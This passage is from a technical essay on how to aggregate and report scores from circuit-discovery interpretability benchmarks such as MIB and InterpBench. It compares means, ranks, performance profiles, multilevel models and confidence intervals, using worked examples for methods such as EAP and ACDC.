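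The geometric mean fixes the inconsistency but has drawbacks. In the computer example, A and B tie, although B finishes both programs in 70 seconds and A takes 110. With CMD, a single score of 0.00 makes the whole geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Scores near zero are almost as troublesome, because a printed 0.01 may stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015, a threefold range. An improvement from 0.02 to 0.01 also counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.20. That may be sensible for running times, but for CMD the second improvement matters far more.

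Mueller and colleagues also address unequal scales with a second leaderboard column, "Score", which passes every value through the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) before averaging, so that no single column dominates. Because the curve flattens as x grows, a rise in CPR from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to a cell's contribution, while a rise from 2 to 3 adds only 0.07. This limits the influence of cells such as IOI in Gemma-2, where EAP-IG-inputs reaches a CPR of 3.20. The curve is almost straight over the range of these methods' CMD scores, and their order is the same as under the plain mean.

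### Adding up ranks instead of scores

Ranks avoid the question of scale. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, propose ranking the systems on each task, then ordering them by the sum of their ranks. This is the Borda count, a voting rule, with each task's ranking counted as one ballot. It gives the same order as the mean rank. One of their examples shows how using ranks changes the result. Ranks are in brackets, with lower scores ranked as better.

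| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.3 (3) | 0.1 (2) | 0.0 (1) |
| Task 2 | 5 (3) | 4 (2) | 3 (1) |
| Task 3 | 10 (1) | 13 (2) | 15 (3) |
| Task 4 | 0.02 (2) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (3) |
| Task 5 | 1.0 (1) | 2.2 (3) | 2.0 (2) |
| Task 6 | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (2) | 0.2 (1) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 |
| Sum of ranks | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The sum of scores puts A first and C last, and the sum of ranks does the opposite. Task 3 alone causes this reversal, because its scores differ by up to 5 while those on task 4 differ by 0.02. Without task 3, C would also have the best sum of scores.

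The Borda count approximates the Kemeny consensus, which Colombo and colleagues regard as the ideal. The Kemeny consensus is the ordering that disagrees least with the tasks, counting one disagreement each time a task orders a pair of systems the other way. The three systems in the example have only six possible orderings. C, B, A is the consensus because it has seven disagreements and every other ordering has at least nine. With many systems, searching for the consensus becomes impractical, so the Borda count is used instead.

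On three collections of language tasks (GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME), the mean and the Borda count gave the same top system but ranked some of the others differently. On XTREME, the system ranked third by the mean was sixth by the Borda count. The differences were larger when Colombo and colleagues ranked systems on each test item. In eight of nine datasets, the mean and two versions of the rank method gave three different winners.

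Colombo and colleagues also argue that ranks are more robust. In a simulation with 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks and measured the error in the final ranking. The error became large after two to five reversed tasks with the mean, depending on the setting, and after 10 or 11 with the best rank method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mean, because scores were spread at least as widely on the reversed tasks as on the others, which gave the reversed tasks at least as much weight. The simulation still shows that ranks limit how much any one task can distort the final ranking.

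Ranks discard the size of every difference. EAP-IG-activations has the best mean rank on CMD because it beats EAP-IG-inputs in four cells and loses in three, but its wins add up to 0.06 and its losses to 0.35. Three of the wins are by 0.01, the smallest gap visible at two decimals, and four more cells are tied, so a third decimal could change the order.

### How a third method can reverse the order of two others

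A mean score depends only on the method's own results, but a mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the table. *MIB*'s CPR results contain a full reversal. They include NAP-IG, a method that scores neurons instead of edges. Between EAP and NAP-IG alone, EAP wins six cells and NAP-IG five, so EAP has the better mean rank, 1.45 to 1.55. Adding EAP-IG-inputs to the comparison changes this:

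| | EAP | NAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Cells won against the other | 6 | 5 |
| Mean rank, two methods | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Cells in which EAP-IG-inputs does better | 11 | 8, plus one tie |
| Mean rank, three methods | 2.45 | 2.32 |

EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP everywhere, so EAP's six wins are now second places. NAP-IG keeps two first places and ties for another, which puts it ahead of EAP on wins. Neither method's scores have changed, and the mean CPR is still 0.93 for EAP and 0.89 for NAP-IG. Adding a new method to a benchmark ranked this way can therefore change the order of two older ones.

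Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the 1950s about voting. In their version, no benchmark that uses only the rankings on each task can always meet three conditions when any combination of rankings may occur:

- No single task dictates the overall order.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall order.
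- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Mean rank and win rate meet the first two conditions but fail the third. In an example by Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks. Four tasks give the order 1, 2, 3, three tasks give 2, 3, 1, and two tasks give 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 pairwise comparisons, and model 3 wins seven. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model that always ranks below model 2 but often above model 1 or 3. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16 (the paper prints 17), so adding the fourth model breaks the tie in model 2's favor.

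Deciding each pair separately by majority would meet the third condition, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. In the same example, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so the majorities form a cycle. This doesn't happen in the CMD results. EAP-IG-activations beats EAP-IG-inputs in four cells to three, EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP by the same margin, and EAP-IG-activations beats EAP in five cells to three.

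### Do diverse tasks make rankings unstable?

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt looked for a similar weakness in them. They imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks all the differences between models on that task by the same factor without changing their order. In a mean over tasks, it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. For each of several benchmarks, they searched for the noise levels that changed the overall ranking most.

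The more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more the ranking could change. The correlation between disagreement and ranking change was 0.96, but the data included two artificial extremes, identical tasks and random scores, which would raise any correlation. The worst noise levels reversed 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, and 11% on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike. Even when Zhang and Hardt kept at least half the answers on every OpenLLM task, they could reverse 13% of the pairs and move one model by 45% of the possible distance.

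They ran a similar test on 11 benchmarks that use win rates. They took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half the benchmarks, at least one model moved at least half the possible distance in the ranking.

Both tests find the worst case, but in practice nobody chooses noise levels or competitors to change the ranking. The first test also allows one task to have a hundred times the weight of another, which few people would call an irrelevant change. Still, the general point holds for *MIB* because its designers deliberately chose varied tasks, and a benchmark like that will often have close rankings that depend on the weights. More similar tasks would give a steadier ranking but cover fewer kinds of mechanism.

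### Missing cells

An average over the available cells can favour a method that wasn't run on the difficult ones. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a method that learns which edges to keep, has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2, 0.03 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 and 0.20 on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. Its mean of 0.087 is better than the mean of 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations over all 11 cells. But on the three cells they share, EAP-IG-activations averages 0.03, and UGS never beats it. Mueller and colleagues couldn't run UGS on the larger models because it needs too much memory, and those models include the cells where EAP-IG-activations does worst.

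Comparing methods only on their shared cells is fair to both, but the answer then covers only small models. Filling the gaps lets the comparison cover the whole table, at the price of an assumption. One could assume that UGS keeps the same distance from another method everywhere:

| Reference method | UGS minus reference, three shared cells | Reference, 11 cells | Estimate for UGS, 11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
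| EAP | +0.003 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | +0.043 | 0.068 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | +0.057 | 0.095 | 0.15 |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost two, so three small-model cells are a poor guide to the other eight. A harsher rule assigns a method the random-circuit score in every cell where nobody could run it, which raises UGS's mean to 0.55. This rule is reasonable for a user who needs one method for all models, since they can't use a method that doesn't fit in memory. But the resulting mean doesn't measure the quality of the circuits UGS would find on a machine with enough memory.

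Missing scores are also a problem for rank methods, because mean ranks over unequal sets of competitors aren't comparable. Coming second of nine, for example, is better than coming second of two. Zhang and Hardt left out benchmarks with many missing scores. To measure how much tasks disagreed, they filled the remaining gaps with estimates from similar models, which they suspect made some of their results less accurate.

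### Why the whole-vector swap wins at the best layer

A mean and an extreme can also disagree inside a single cell. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, DAS led by the mean over layers and the whole-vector swap led at the best layer. The results of Mueller and colleagues for easy science questions in the same model show this reversal with more methods. The figures are success rates for the answer token, in per cent. DBM (desiderata-based masking) is a method that learns which parts of a vector to swap, with the vector written in one of three ways:

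| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| DBM on neurons | 82 | 99 |
| DBM on principal components | 78 | 98 |
| DBM on sparse autoencoder features | 70 | 89 |
| Swapping the whole vector | 63 | 100 |

DAS ranks first by the mean and fourth by the best layer. Swapping the whole vector, which involves no search for the variable, ranks last by the mean and first by the best layer. In all five combinations of task and model where the variable is the answer token, DAS has the highest mean, and the whole-vector swap has the highest or joint highest score at its best layer.

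Mueller and colleagues explain why in an appendix. The model's answer is computed from the last layer's vector at the last token, so replacing that whole vector replaces the answer. A perfect score there is guaranteed and doesn't show that the method has isolated anything. Replacing the whole vector doesn't work for the three attributes of cities, because a successful swap must change one attribute and leave the others alone. For these attributes, DAS ranks first under both summaries in both models.

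The mean over layers also involves a maximum, because Mueller and colleagues first pick the best token position at each layer. The mean is useful for judging how reliably a method can separate a variable from everything else in the vector. Someone who needs only one good place to intervene cares more about the best layer, but should choose that layer on one set of prompts, measure its score on another, and exclude locations where success is guaranteed.

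### The case for the plain mean

Colombo and colleagues call the mean "seriously flawed" because tasks may use different scales, and because rescaling doesn't account for how hard each task is. The first objection matters little for CMD, where random circuits score about the same in every cell, but it matters more for CPR, which has no upper limit. The second objection applies to every summary in some form, since mean ranks also count a narrow win the same on an easy task as on a hard one.

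The mean also has practical advantages. It is the expected score on a task drawn at random from the set. The difference between two means equals the mean of the differences, so readers can trace a lead back to particular cells, such as the two science cells that pull down EAP-IG-activations. Differences between medians or trimmed means don't break down this way. Adding a method to the table can't change the order of the others, and readers who prefer other weights can apply them to the published cells.

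The main weakness of a weighted mean is that a large gain on one task can offset a failure on another. For the three methods here, a weighted mean with stated weights still seems the best summary score, because the large differences between them are real and a summary that omits or shrinks them would hide the most useful finding in the table. EAP-IG-inputs is the safest choice of the three, though its lead over EAP on the public test set is so small that changing the weights can erase it.

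## How far do scores spread across tasks, and what explains it?

The mean score can be far from the score on every task. Geng and colleagues ran EAP on ten InterpBench networks and measured how often its circuits gave the same answers as the full network. Mean agreement was 86.7%, but eight tasks scored between 95.7% and 99.7%, and the other two scored 59.1% and 25.8%.

Each score is itself an average. Geng and colleagues ran EAP 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and each time took a circuit the same size as the true one. They then tested all the distinct circuits on the same 100 new prompts.

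| InterpBench task | Edges listed | Edges after conversion | EAP (%) | EAP-IG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113: reverse the sequence if it is in ascending order | 30 | 587 | 59.07 | 100.00 |
| 97: scale the sequence by its largest element | 20 | 127 | 25.82 | 100.00 |
| 2: reverse the sequence | 14 | 177 | 99.70 | 100.00 |
| 82: halve the numbers in the second half | 10 | 176 | 98.07 | 100.00 |
| 111: return the last element, then zeros | 14 | 112 | 97.07 | 99.79 |
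| 45: double the first half | 9 | 110 | 98.01 | 99.70 |
| 58: mirror the first half onto the second | 13 | 111 | 95.69 | 100.00 |
| 93: swap an element with the next if its position is odd | 13 | 111 | 97.57 | 100.00 |
| 103: swap consecutive numbers | 13 | 111 | 96.66 | 100.00 |
| 25: rescale token frequencies to between 0 and 1 | 10 | 72 | 99.14 | 99.97 |

The median, 97.3%, describes the usual result well but doesn't reflect either failure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer means, which "capture tailed behavior that medians mask". EAP's mean, 86.7%, does reflect the failures, but it doesn't show whether EAP is mediocre everywhere or very good on most tasks and bad on a few. ACDC averages 97.9% on the same ten tasks, 11 points more than EAP. On the eight tasks where EAP works, the two methods are nearly equal, at 97.9%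 and 97.7%.

On the other two tasks, EAP's circuits are badly wrong. They do about as well as the true circuits did after Geng and colleagues replaced a fifth of their edges at random (58% on task 113 and 29% on task 97). EAP-IG scores at or near 100% on all ten tasks.

### When the task itself limits the score

A low score doesn't always mean the method failed. On Docstring, a task of completing Python documentation, EAP scores only 28%, but the published circuit scores only 34%. The tests with swapped edges provide a floor for comparison, which in this table is the average score of published circuits with three quarters of their edges swapped out. The last column shows where EAP falls between this floor and the intact published circuit.

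| Task in a natural model | Floor (%) | Published circuit (%) | EAP (%) | EAP, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 47.7 | 99.0 | 90.5 | 0.83 |
| Greater-Than | 53.7 | 99.7 | 95.8 | 0.92 |
| Docstring | 10.9 | 34.0 | 27.9 | 0.74 |
| Acronyms | 27.0 | 87.7 | 84.3 | 0.94 |

The raw scores span 68 points, but the rescaled scores range only from 0.74 to 0.94, so most of the raw spread comes from the tasks' different floors and ceilings. The same rescaling doesn't fix EAP's results on the two bad InterpBench tasks, where it scores 0.58 and 0.20.

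A narrow range of scores can also hide a failure. On task 111, circuits with three quarters of their edges swapped still agree with the network on 90% of answers, probably because the right answer is zero at nearly every position. EAP's score of 97% on this task is therefore weak evidence that it found the circuit.

### Box plots, dot plots and performance profiles

In a box plot, the box covers the middle half of the scores, a line marks the median, and separate points usually mark outliers. EAP's box runs from 95.7% to 98.1%, with two points far below it. Some authors instead extend a line from the box to the lowest score, which makes the same data look like a long tail and hides the gap between 59% and 96%.

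Box plots also don't show which task each score came from. Gupta and colleagues published box plots of AUROC for five methods on their 16 main networks, and a bar chart of each method's difference from ACDC on every network. Only the bar chart shows that ACDC, one of the best methods overall, scores lower than every method except EAP on the network that checks whether a token's length is odd or even. They left explaining this result for future work.

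A dot plot puts one dot per task on a line for each method. With ten tasks, it takes hardly more space than a box plot and shows every score. If each task keeps the same colour or label throughout, readers can also see whether methods fail on the same tasks. On tasks 113 and 97, ACDC and edge SP both score above 97%, so these tasks aren't hard in general. Among the natural-model tasks, edge SP drops to 33% on acronyms, while the other methods score 83% to 86%. Geng and colleagues had adapted edge SP to select attention heads instead of edges for this task, which may explain its low score.

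A performance profile shows the share of tasks on which a method scores above each possible threshold. For the ten InterpBench tasks, the shares are:

| Score above | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 96% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 97% | 60% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
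| 98% | 40% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 100% | 10% | 60% |

EAP's profile is flat between 60% and 95% because none of its task scores fall in that range. A profile crosses the 50% line at the median, and the area under it equals the mean. Using these profiles, someone who needs at least 96% agreement on every task would choose ACDC over edge SP, although edge SP has a slightly higher mean (98.2% against 97.9%) and passes 99% on far more tasks.

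When two profiles cross, as these do between 97% and 98%, the better method depends on the threshold. Small crossings are not very reliable, though, because with ten tasks a single task moves the curve by 10 points. Profiles also don't identify the tasks, so two methods with identical profiles may fail on different ones.

### Four suspected causes

Circuit size is the most obvious possible explanation. Tasks 113 and 97 have the most listed edges and the two lowest scores. If size were irrelevant, the probability of the two largest circuits getting the two lowest scores would be only 1 in 45. But this figure overstates the evidence for size, since anyone who checks several possible causes after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding one that fits.

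The pattern also depends on how edges are counted. By the count after conversion, which determines how many edges EAP has to return, task 97 ranks only fourth, and two tasks with larger circuits score 98% and nearly 100%. Geng and colleagues chose the ten largest circuits that passed their checks, so their results don't show how EAP does on small ones. If the scores for Khan and colleagues' 84 circuits, which have one to ten components each, were split by size instead of pooled, they would allow a wider test of whether large circuits are harder to explain.

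The second possible explanation is the type of output. Even the true circuits score poorly in Gupta and colleagues' two regression networks, whose numerical outputs have to meet a strict tolerance. But these low scores don't show that the circuits are harder to find, because they come from scoring circuits already known to be correct. The discovery methods also optimised different measures on the two types of task, so any difference between the task types could come from the measure.

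More regression tasks would help, but the full collection has only three, and two of them compute the same fraction of "x" tokens for different sequence lengths. All ten tasks in the EAP example are classification tasks, so output type can't explain the spread in its scores.

Gupta and colleagues suggested a third cause after finding that EAP and both forms of SP, which all rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. They inspected their networks by hand and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to match the intended circuit perfectly. They didn't test this explanation, and their EAP-IG result is a partial counterexample, because that method also relies on gradients but was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

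Small gradients alone shouldn't hurt EAP, because it ranks edges, and dividing every gradient by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged. They would hurt it only if they were too small on some edges and not on others. The degree of training doesn't separate the two bad tasks from the rest either, since all ten networks reached at least 99.9% on every measure of agreement.

The contrast between EAP and EAP-IG suggests a more specific explanation, which is curvature. If a network's response flattens near the original input, a slope measured only there can make an important edge look irrelevant. Averaging the slope over 30 points usually avoids this. Comparing EAP's estimates with exact edge effects in networks 113 and 97 would test this explanation. Running EAP on copies of a network saved at several stages of training would test the role of perfect training.

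A fourth possible explanation is the model family. Geng and colleagues find that faithfulness scores misrank circuits from discovery methods more often in natural models than in InterpBench networks, but they caution that the two groups also differ in their tasks and in the circuits compared. Gupta and colleagues controlled for the task by running ACDC on both compiled and trained networks for the same programs. Its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version for all but five tasks. This tendency is modest, especially since ties count in favour of the compiled networks and the trained networks usually have extra attention heads to search.

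*MIB* also tests some tasks in several models. Of Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, Llama-3.1 gives EAP its best CMD on IOI but its worst on multiple choice. So none of the three is easiest for EAP on both tasks, and model family can't explain much unless the task is also specified.

### Separating real differences from noise

Scores would differ somewhat between tasks even if the method were equally good on all of them, because each score has its own error. If the errors are independent, the two kinds of variation add up:

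observed variance ≈ between-task variance + mean squared standard error

The observed variance of EAP's ten scores is 606, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 24.6 points. Geng and colleagues print these scores without standard errors, but one can calculate a limit. A quantity between 0 and 100 with mean m has a variance of at most m(100 − m), which it reaches only if every single result is 0 or 100. With 30 circuits and 100 prompts, the squared standard error is therefore at most about

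m(100 − m) × (1/30 + 1/100)

This gives 83 for task 97 and an average of 26 over the ten tasks. Subtracting that average from the observed variance of 606 leaves a between-task variance of at least 580, or a standard deviation of at least 24 points. Even on the most pessimistic assumption, at least 95% of the observed variance reflects real differences between tasks.

The eight high scores, however, have an observed variance of only 1.7, while the upper limit on the noise averages 9.5. The actual noise is probably far below that limit, but without standard errors we can't tell whether EAP is really better on task 2 than on task 58. When the estimated noise exceeds the observed variance, the formula gives a negative between-task variance, which researchers usually report as zero.

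The between-task variance here also includes random variation in training, because each InterpBench task has only one network. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the random seed hardly affected training on some tasks but strongly affected it on others. EAP might therefore score quite differently on a second network for task 97. The limit on the noise also covers only the sampled prompts and runs, not the effect of settings such as the choice of replacement.

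Scores from several methods can show whether tasks are hard for all of them or only for some. A two-way analysis of variance on the 40 scores of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge SP gives a variance of −0.9 for difficulty common to all methods, which counts as zero. The variance specific to particular combinations of method and task, including noise, is 154. The hard tasks in this table are hard only for EAP. Comparing methods on the same tasks cancels only the difficulty they share, so method-specific difficulty still affects the comparison.

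Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, carried out this kind of decomposition on 30,859 runs of AI agents from 22 benchmarks. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as the share of variance in the scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

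reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk))

M is the variance between models, T the variance specific to pairs of model and task, S the variance specific to pairs of model and scaffold, and E the remaining variance. With n tasks and k scaffolds, a benchmark's reliability is M/(M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk)). If M = 1, T = 4, S = 1 and E = 4, a benchmark with 40 tasks and two scaffolds has a reliability of 0.61. With infinitely many tasks, T/n and E/(nk) fall to zero but S/k remains, so reliability only rises to 0.67. In their data, infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

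In a circuit benchmark, the replacement for activations outside the circuit plays a role similar to the scaffold, so a benchmark that uses only one replacement has k = 1.

### Multilevel models and partial pooling

A multilevel model estimates the individual task scores and their spread together. In its simplest form, each task has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the observed score adds an error with standard error s. The best estimate of a task's true score is then a compromise between its own result and the overall mean:

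estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This compromise is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. Suppose a method's mean AUROC is 0.80 and its true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks. On one task it scores 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10. Then w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.70. If the standard error were only 0.02, w would be 0.96 and the estimate 0.61, because the model pulls a more precise score less toward the mean.

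The usual teaching example is Donald Rubin's "eight schools" data on the effects of coaching pupils for a test. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) uses it as the simplest of three case studies because its solution can be derived by hand.

This simple version fits EAP's scores poorly. With the largest possible noise, the formula would move task 97 from 26% to 33%, towards a mean of 87% that no task scores near. Shrinkage helps when tasks cluster around a common value, but these look like two groups. A distribution with heavier tails or a mixture of two distributions would fit better, but ten tasks are too few to choose between them confidently.

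The upper limit of 100% causes another difficulty. Hardy and colleagues warn that normal approximations are particularly misleading near the lowest or highest possible score, and they model each success or failure directly through its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap from 95.7% to 99.7% is 4 percentage points and the gap from 59.1% to 95.7% is 36.6, but each is 2.7 in log-odds. Both scales are legitimate, since the smaller gap cuts the error rate by a factor of 14 and the larger one by a factor of 9.5. So the eight "similar" tasks are similar only in percentage points. A log-odds model needs the counts of successes and failures, because a score of exactly 100%, which EAP-IG reaches on seven of the ten tasks, has infinite log-odds.

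*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) offers a framework and software for multilevel models in AI evaluation. One example estimates the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling the questions gives about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. The multilevel estimate lies midway between the two domains' scores, and its interval is much wider than one based on the usual standard error.

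Luettgau and colleagues say that such models remain stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This claim is plausible for individual scores, because the model uses the other scores to help estimate each one, but less so for the spread between groups. With only two domains, there is almost no evidence about how much domains vary in general, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, the assumption the analyst supplies in advance. Their prior puts about 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds, although the two domains differ by about 1.8.

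Priors can even determine the conclusion. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) simulated two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B was truly better only on the smallest task, where it got 115 answers right and model A got 100. On the other tasks, both got exactly half right. A bootstrap analysis could not distinguish the two, but a multilevel model correctly ranked B higher.

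The prior for B, however, was centred on 52.5% accuracy and the prior for A on 50%, each with the weight of 4,000 imaginary questions. The estimated lead is about 0.013, and B would have led by 0.012 even if it had answered exactly half the questions correctly on every task. Because nearly all of the lead came from the chosen priors, the example is weak evidence for shrinkage, although Longjohn and colleagues intended it to show how prior knowledge can steady a noisy score.

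### Adding task properties to the model

A multilevel model can also include covariates, which are measured properties of the tasks such as circuit size or output type. If a covariate explains why some tasks score lower, the unexplained between-task variance falls. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well language models' self-assessments predict their performance, provides a template. It models each language model's AUROC on each task using the task's category and the model's accuracy on that task, with a separate baseline for each model. Including accuracy keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for differences between categories.

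Straight-line fits to EAP's ten scores show how fragile such an explanation can be. The number of listed edges accounts for 51% of the variance, but the number of edges after conversion accounts for only 15%. Even the better line predicts 71% for task 97, where EAP scores 26%. With ten tasks and two failures, almost any property that happens to be extreme on those two tasks will seem to explain much of the variance. Covariates become useful with more tasks, chosen so that size, output type and kind of network don't all change together.

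An arXiv search found no multilevel models applied to interpretability benchmarks, though it could have missed some. The closest work is probably the variance analysis by van der Ben and colleagues, but the features they studied have no known mechanism.

There is a reasonable but not overwhelming case for trying multilevel models on circuit benchmarks. The US standards agency NIST finds in its report AI 800-3 that well-specified mixed models, a common type of multilevel model, give accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods while estimating the uncertainty more efficiently. They also require more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. For a table as small as EAP's, printing all ten scores with their standard errors would help readers more than a model. The models should be useful for larger collections such as the 86 InterpBench networks, provided researchers publish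 results for individual runs and prompts and train more than one network for at least some of the tasks.

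## What does a confidence interval around the average cover?

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a benchmark average, the right width depends on what would change between repetitions. If only the prompts would change, the true value is the method's average on the same tasks. If the tasks would change too, the true value is the method's average over the population the tasks came from.

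NIST makes this distinction for questions instead of tasks, and calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for which questions were chosen. Two language models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the larger set of similar questions.

Statisticians call the tasks fixed in the first case and random in the second. The choice depends on the claim being made and can't be determined from the data. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends treating the models as random if the conclusion is about competent language models in general, and as fixed if it is only about the models used.

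The same scores can look more reliable when tasks are treated as fixed rather than random. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses automated scores for exams with two essay tasks. Lasting differences between people have a variance of 1.158. Differences in how people do on particular tasks add 0.18 after averaging over the two tasks, and other errors add 0.16. If the tasks are treated as random, the 0.18 counts as error and the reliability is 1.158 / 1.498 = 0.77. If they are treated as fixed, the 0.18 counts as part of what the exam measures and the reliability is 1.338 / 1.498 = 0.89.

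### Two standard errors

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks with n prompts each. The score on prompt j of task t is

y = μ + b + e

Here μ is the average over the population of tasks, b is the difference between task t's true score and μ, and e is the further deviation on prompt j. The variance of b across tasks is τ², and the variance of e across prompts is σ². The benchmark average is μ plus the mean of the T values of b plus the mean of the Tn values of e.

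If the tasks are fixed, the values of b are part of the target, and the only error is the mean of e. If the tasks are random, the target is μ alone, and the mean of b is a second source of error. With independent draws, this gives

standard error for these tasks = √(σ² / (Tn))

standard error for the population = √(τ² / T + σ² / (Tn))

The table uses made-up values of 10 percentage points for τ and 40 for σ.

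| Tasks | Prompts per task | Total prompts | Standard error, these tasks | Standard error, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2.02 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.63 | 1.70 |

With ten tasks, using a hundred times as many prompts cuts the first standard error by a factor of ten but barely changes the second, which can't fall below √(τ² / T) = 3.16. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 40 tasks reduces the second far more, without increasing the first.

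Benchmarks that use language models as judges have a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that judges differ in their views of particular systems, and that only adding judges, not test items, can average out these differences. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a similar limit when a language model answers each question several times. In his example, two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Running a circuit-discovery method with more seeds on the same tasks can likewise reduce the variance only so far.

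Researchers don't need to estimate τ and σ separately to get the population standard error. The observed task scores already vary for both reasons, so their standard deviation divided by √T covers both terms. For the fixed tasks, the calculation instead uses each task's own standard error:

√(s₁² + … + s_T²) / T

Using the spread between tasks here would give an interval that is too wide.

### The t-interval for EAP's average

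EAP's ten InterpBench scores have a mean of 86.7% and a standard deviation of 24.6 points, mostly because two tasks score far below the rest. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error is 24.6 / √10 = 7.8. The usual 95% interval multiplies this by 2.26, a value from the t distribution that accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only ten scores. The result is 86.7 ± 17.6, or about 69% to 104%, even though agreement can't exceed 100%.

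Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values but not fix their cause. The t-interval assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be roughly normal. Eight scores near 98% and two failures don't fit a normal distribution, and ten tasks are too few to make the average roughly normal.

Suppose each of EAP's ten scores is equally common in a population, so that the true mean is 86.7%. A random sample of ten tasks has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of containing neither kind of failure. The scores in such a sample are all near 98%, so the t-interval is only about 2 points wide and misses the true mean. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true mean at most 89% of the time. A researcher with such a sample would also see no sign of a problem, because the interval would look precise.

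In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured such failures for language model benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely in small samples.

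The normal formula also gives a zero-width interval when every answer is right. This matters for EAP-IG, which scores exactly 100% on seven of the ten tasks. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from about 96% to 100% when a circuit matches the full model on all 100 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this interval or a simple Bayesian one.

The Wilson interval suits the prompts within one task, but an average over tasks needs a method that accounts for how prompts are grouped into tasks. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups of differing difficulty, and only a Bayesian multilevel model had the right coverage at every sample size. This test favoured the Bayesian model somewhat, since the simulated accuracies came from the same distributions that the model assumes. When they tried mismatched assumptions, their Bayesian intervals still generally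 had coverage no worse than that of normal intervals.

Evan Miller is less worried about normal intervals and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases, but he assumes a large number of questions. Here, a claim about a population of tasks rests on only ten tasks.

### Resampling prompts, tasks or both

A bootstrap interval depends on the same choice of target, because whatever the researcher doesn't resample is treated as fixed.

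Resampling prompts within each task gives an interval for the average on these ten tasks. Geng and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their misranking rates this way, so their estimates don't account for a different choice of tasks. With 100 prompts per task, the upper limit on the noise in EAP's scores means that the standard error of its ten-task average is at most about 0.8 points, which gives an interval of 86.7 ± 1.5 or narrower. Resampling EAP's 30 runs as well raises the limit on the interval to about ± 3.2.

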